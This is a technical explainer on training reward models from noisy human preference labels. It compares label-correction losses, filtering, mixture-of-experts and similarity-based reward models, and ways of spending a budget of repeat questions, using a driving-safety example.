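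Another defence compares each label with those of similar examples instead of with the model's prediction. Pan and colleagues' SelectiveRM matches the recorded labels with predictions for answers of similar meaning, but only has to match a chosen share of them. Labels that clash with those of similar examples are the hardest to match, so they drop out. This could catch some errors that RIME misses, but it might also remove a correct "unsafe" label from a clip that looks like many safe ones except for a wheel briefly on the grass.

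### Correcting the loss

If people reverse their answers at a known rate e, a change to the loss can cancel the effect on average. The corrected loss, which Chowdhury and colleagues used for DPO, is

[(1 − e) × loss(label) − e × loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2e).

To see why it works, let A be the loss on the correct label and B the loss on its reverse. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − e and reversed with probability e, so the average corrected loss is

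If preference labels are flipped at random at a known rate, the training loss can be corrected so that the flips don't bias it. Suppose each label is flipped with probability e, where e is less than one half. Let A be the reward model's loss on the correct label and B its loss on the flipped label. The corrected loss is [(1 − e)A − eB] / (1 − 2e) when the recorded label is correct, and [(1 − e)B − eA] / (1 − 2e) when it has been flipped. Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the correct label: {(1 − e)[(1 − e)A − eB] + e[(1 − e)B − eA]} / (1 − 2e) = [(1 − e)² − e²]A / (1 − 2e) = A.

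The B terms cancel, and (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e. The correction is therefore unbiased, meaning its average is the loss clean labels would give.

The price is variance. The corrected loss takes one of two values, which differ by |A − B| / (1 − 2e), so its standard deviation is

|A − B| × √(e(1 − e)) / (1 − 2e).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, |A − B| is the difference in return. For a difference of 2.20, the true loss is 0.11, but the standard deviation of the corrected loss is 1.5 at a flip rate of 20% and 5.4 at 40%. Estimating the average to within about 0.1 takes about 215 labels at 20% and 2,900 at 40%. The formula divides by zero at 50%.

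This loss also has no lower bound, because the subtracted term grows without limit as the model becomes more confident. If each pair has only one label, a large network can keep reducing the loss by fitting every label more strongly, including the wrong ones.

Label smoothing instead replaces each label of 1 with 1 − e and each label of 0 with e, which stops the difference in return from growing beyond log((1 − e)/e). DROPJ's ordinary label of 0.75 amounts to smoothing with e = 0.25, applied only to answers that aren't about safety. Smoothing limits the damage from a memorised error but doesn't undo the bias from flipped answers. With 20% of answers flipped, smoothing with e = 0.2 lowers the best-fitting difference in return for a unanimous preference further, from 1.39 to 0.75.

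The third option is to account for labelling errors in the prediction. If the reward model gives an answer probability p and a fraction e of answers are flipped, that answer appears in the data with probability (1 − e)p + e(1 − p). The loss is the negative log of this probability. Christiano and colleagues used this method in 2017 with a 5% error rate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive a loss that differs from this one only by a constant.

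The losses differ most in how strongly a label pulls on the model. This table gives the pull for e = 0.2. A negative number means the label pulls the model away from the recorded answer.

| Loss | Model gives the answer 1% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Label smoothing | 0.79 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Unbiased correction | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Errors in the prediction | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

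When the reward model's prediction accounts for labelling errors, a label that strongly contradicts the model has almost no effect. This works like a gradual version of RIME's filter and has the same weakness. If the reward model is confident that driving on the grass is good, a correct safety answer corrects it with a strength of 0.03 instead of 0.99.

Wang and colleagues tested all four losses on conversation and summarisation data, using two small language models. They reversed 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels, on top of the errors already in the data. Each reward model then chose the best of 20 answers, and GPT-5 judged whether the choice beat the language model's default answer. The next table shows the win rates averaged over both models and both datasets.

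| Loss | 0% reversed | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
| Label smoothing | 76.5% | 71.3% | 63.2% |
| Unbiased correction | 74.9% | 73.0% | 64.5% |
| Errors in the prediction | 78.3% | 76.0% | 70.0% |

Smoothing made little difference. The unbiased correction lost about a point with no added errors and gained three at 40%. Putting the errors into the prediction worked best at every rate, losing only 8 points between 0% and 40%, compared with 14.5 for ordinary training. The paper gives no estimate of the variation between runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

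Developers rarely know the error rate, so Wang and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune. They prove that guessing too high does no harm, but the proof assumes that everyone prefers the same answer. If 70% of people prefer one clip and nobody makes a mistake, a model set to a 20% error rate will estimate that share at 83%. If the true share is 80% or more, its estimate will be 100%. A mild preference for speed and a near-universal dislike of crashes could then both look unanimous.

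### When error rates differ

Assuming a single error rate causes more serious problems if people make more mistakes about safety than about ordinary driving. Suppose half of the queries are safety-critical. On those queries, everyone prefers the safe clip, but 20% of answers are wrong because brief hazards are easy to miss. On the rest, 90% of people prefer the faster clip and 4% of answers are wrong. The average error rate is 12%.

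| Loss | Difference in return, safe over unsafe | Difference in return, faster over slower |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.39 | 1.88 |
| Corrected at 12% for all | 2.14 | 4.13 |
| Corrected at 20% and 4% | No upper limit | 2.20 |

The average error rate of 12% is too low for the safety answers and too high for the others, so correcting every answer at that rate makes the preference for speed almost twice as strong as the preference for safety. The two racing-car labellers seem to have had the opposite pattern, with errors on about 1% of critical queries and 13% of the rest. For them, a single correction rate would have exaggerated the preference for safety, which is a less dangerous error.

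*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate error rate, e, for each comparison. Its method, FA-DPO, includes the errors in the prediction as before, but a small statistical model calculates e from features such as the length of the answers and how confidently the language model tells them apart. Training alternates between the two models. If e exceeds one half, the method in effect reverses the label.

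The researchers tested FA-DPO on errors that followed a pattern. A randomly chosen rule gave each pair an error score based on its features, and the researchers reversed the label wherever the score was high enough. On HH_Golden, a dataset with large differences in quality, reversing 10% of the labels cut ordinary DPO's win rate from 87.0% to 34.1%. Its pairwise accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 93.5%, so accuracy was again a poor indicator of the damage. FA-DPO's win rate with the same share of labels reversed was 88.9%. With 40% reversed, the win rate was 26.9% for ordinary DPO and 78.6% for FA-DPO.

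These gains probably overstate what the method could do with human errors. The researchers gave the estimator only the length features, to avoid a perfect match with the rule that made the errors, but length was still part of that rule. The formula (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) also gives the same result if p becomes 1 − p and e becomes 1 − e, so it is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether people dislike long answers or like them and always report the opposite. FA-DPO depends on the language model learning the true preference first, and the proof that its error estimates converge assumes that the model has done so.

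A few trusted labels can resolve this ambiguity. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets aside 5% of the data as clean and uses it to estimate, for each answer, the chances that people mark it bad when it is good and good when it is bad. A network proposes these two error rates, and a formula uses them to infer the probable true labels. The algorithm compares these inferred labels with clean labels for similar answers and adjusts the rates until the two match. The reward model then trains with an unbiased correction that uses both rates.

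On HelpSteer, this reward model explained 34% of the variation in the clean test labels. With one rate for all answers it explained 10%, and with no correction it did worse than always predicting the average. The researchers also trained policies on the reward models and tested them on harmful requests from HarmBench. One eight-billion-parameter model scored 0.794 for safety with the correction, compared with 0.665 with ordinary training and 0.749 with the strongest alternative. This is unusually direct evidence that a correction can improve a policy's behaviour and not just the reward model.

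However, the errors were simulated, and the "clean" labels were just the original ones. CleanRM also works with labels for single answers rather than comparisons. That would suit DROPJ's questions about whether each clip is safe, where missed hazards and false alarms have different rates. But 5% of 500 driving queries is only 25, too few to estimate separate rates for many kinds of clip.

### Reward models for conflicting answers

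Some defences keep the labels unchanged and change what the reward model can learn from them. PrefMoE, from Yuan and colleagues, contains four smaller reward models called experts. Another part of the network, the gate, weights the experts for each clip, and the clip's reward is the weighted average of their outputs. On a one-legged hopping robot, one expert seemed to specialise in stability and another in forward progress.

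The table shows average scores for walking, running and hopping, both with the crowd workers' original labels and after the researchers reversed 30% of them. PrefMMT is the same model with a single expert.

| Method | Original labels | 30% more reversed | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefMMT, one expert | 77.4 | 57.0 | 74% |
| PrefMoE, four experts | 84.3 | About 74 | 88% |
| RIME's filter, simple model | 67.3 | 59.8 | 89% |

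PrefMoE had the highest score throughout, but the filter kept just as large a share of its own score. The gap between one expert and four was negligible with answers from 10 people and grew as the number of people rose to 100, even though the number of labels stayed the same. This suggests that the additional experts help with disagreement between people and don't just make the network larger.

Even so, PrefMoE can't represent two people who want opposite things. The gate receives the clip but not the labeller's identity, so every clip still gets a single reward, and opposite tastes in corners would cancel out. Nothing makes the gate favour an expert on stability when safety is at stake, either.

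*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) replaces pairwise comparison with a method called SARA, which puts all the preferred clips in one group and all the rejected clips in another, with tied clips in both. A network learns to summarise random halves of each group so that the two summaries of preferred clips resemble each other and differ from those of rejected clips. The reward for new behaviour is its similarity to the summary of all the preferred clips. A few mislabelled clips have little effect because they share few features with the rest of their group.

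The study compared SARA with Preference Transformer, a Bradley-Terry reward model, with and without a filter that drops the labels with the highest loss. Averaging the published returns over six tasks gives the following results.

| Method | 0% reversed | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA | 78 | 78 | 78 | 71 |
| Preference Transformer | 77 | 77 | 67 | 61 |
| Preference Transformer with filter | 75 | 74 | 71 | 64 |

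SARA's average did not fall until more than 20% of the labels were wrong. But policies trained on the true reward averaged only 76, less than SARA with 20% of its labels reversed. These policies learned from fixed recordings, many of them of skilled behaviour, so even a poor reward could produce a decent policy. Li and colleagues' robots had to find good behaviour for themselves, which was a harder test. The SARA paper reports a statistically significant advantage for SARA, but its test treats four error rates on the same task as independent results, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

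SARA would need changes before it could handle safety answers. The version tested does not penalise resemblance to a rejected clip. It also puts tied clips in both the preferred and rejected groups. DROPJ records two clips of a car on the grass as a tie, so both would count as examples of preferred driving.

### Asking better questions

All these methods try to repair answers after people have given them, but preventing the errors may take less effort. Suppose a person can't judge 20 of 100 comparisons. If they have to guess, about 10 labels will be wrong, and by the earlier counting rule the 100 labels are worth 64 clean ones. If they can skip those 20, they still give 80 clean labels. The racing-car labellers' low error rates depended partly on being allowed to skip.

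When people skip the comparisons they find hard, though, the reward model gets no information about those kinds of situation. A tie at least records that neither clip is clearly better. Li and colleagues doubt that non-experts can reliably recognise when two clips are nearly equal. If non-experts can't, a tie button would prevent fewer errors than tests with scripted teachers suggest.

Asking several times reveals which comparisons are uncertain. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, average repeated votes into a label q and then train against the least favourable label within a certain distance of q. When the model already favours the majority's choice, the label becomes

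q − √(r × q(1 − q)),

where r controls the amount of caution. With r = 0.1, a vote of seven to three gives 0.56 instead of 0.70, while a vote of ten to nothing stays at 1. The method therefore weakens disputed preferences and leaves unanimous ones alone. If each comparison has only one vote, q is always 0 or 1, and the method is identical to ordinary DPO. It also offers no protection if everyone overlooks the same hazard.

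Repeating a question is often less useful than asking a new one. If 20% of answers are wrong, the majority of three answers to the same question is wrong 10.4% of the time. By the counting rule, that majority is worth 0.63 of a clean label, while single answers to three different questions are together worth 1.08 clean labels. Repeats make sense mainly when an individual label is very important or when a network is likely to memorise it.

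Kazantzidis and colleagues propose choosing which questions to repeat by training several reward models (an ensemble) and asking the person again when an answer differs from the models' prediction. This uses much the same signal as RIME's filter, but a false alarm wastes only a few seconds of someone's time instead of losing a correct label.

That difference matters most when errors are rare. Suppose 4 of 380 critical answers are wrong, and the check flags three quarters of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. It would then flag 3 wrong answers and about 19 correct ones. Reversing all 22 automatically would fix 3 errors and create 19. Asking those 22 questions again would take about three minutes.

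Kazantzidis and colleagues tested the check only after the fact, on answers they had deliberately corrupted. The test can show whether the models detect artificial errors, but not whether a person would answer better when asked again. Wu's swapped-answer experiment suggests showing the person both clips again without revealing their earlier choice. The check would also miss hazards that the person and all the models overlook, and it would flag correct answers about situations the models haven't learned yet.

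### The cost of robustness

Any method that gives less weight to surprising labels will also discount some correct ones, so a defence can do harm when the labels are good. In Xu and colleagues' experiments without added errors, the effect varied by method and dataset. On HH_Golden, ordinary DPO had a win rate of 87.0%, compared with 77.3% for the unbiased correction and 70.5% for ROPO, Liang and colleagues' method. Label smoothing and FA-DPO did slightly better than ordinary DPO. On UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO beat every robust method, though the closest was only 0.15 points behind.

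Wang and colleagues' results on UltraFeedback also depended on the model. The unbiased correction lowered the win rate from 68.9% to 63.6% with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, but raised it from 54.3% to 63.9% with a Qwen model of the same size. Because a defence can make results worse, a developer has to compare it with ordinary training on trusted labels.

Rajaram and colleagues say that SARA isn't meant to replace Bradley-Terry models when the feedback is good. With clean labels and recordings of expert hopping, SARA's return was 80, compared with 90 for Preference Transformer and 108 for a method that trains the policy directly on preferences.

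### Dividing a budget of repeat questions

Suppose a team has 500 answers, split into 380 critical and 120 non-critical queries as in the racing-car study, and has time for 100 more questions, which would take about 13 minutes. Its labellers are less careful than the two in the study. They get 10% of the critical queries and 13% of the non-critical ones wrong, which makes 38 wrong critical answers and about 16 wrong non-critical ones.

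The team repeats a query once, asks a third time if the two answers differ, and keeps the majority. On randomly chosen queries, each extra question removes about 0.06 errors if the query is critical and 0.07 if it isn't. The team can do better by repeating only the critical queries whose answers the ensemble flags. If the ensemble again catches three quarters of the wrong answers and flags 5% of the correct ones, the team will repeat about 46 queries, which will take about 73 extra questions.

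| Use of the 100 questions | Critical errors left | Non-critical errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None asked | 38 | 16 |
| All on random non-critical queries | 38 | 9 |
| All on random critical queries | 32 | 16 |
| 73 on flagged critical queries, 27 on random non-critical ones | 15 | 14 |

The last option reduces the critical error rate from 10% to 4%, well below the level at which DROPJ broke down. The calculation assumes that repeated answers are independent, so each should come from a different person where possible.

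If the labellers were as careful as those in the study, only about 4 critical answers would be wrong, and checking the flagged ones would take about 25 questions, leaving 75 for the non-critical queries. The team can find out which case applies by first repeating 20 random critical queries. At a 10% error rate, about four of the repeated answers will differ from the originals, while at 1% usually none will.
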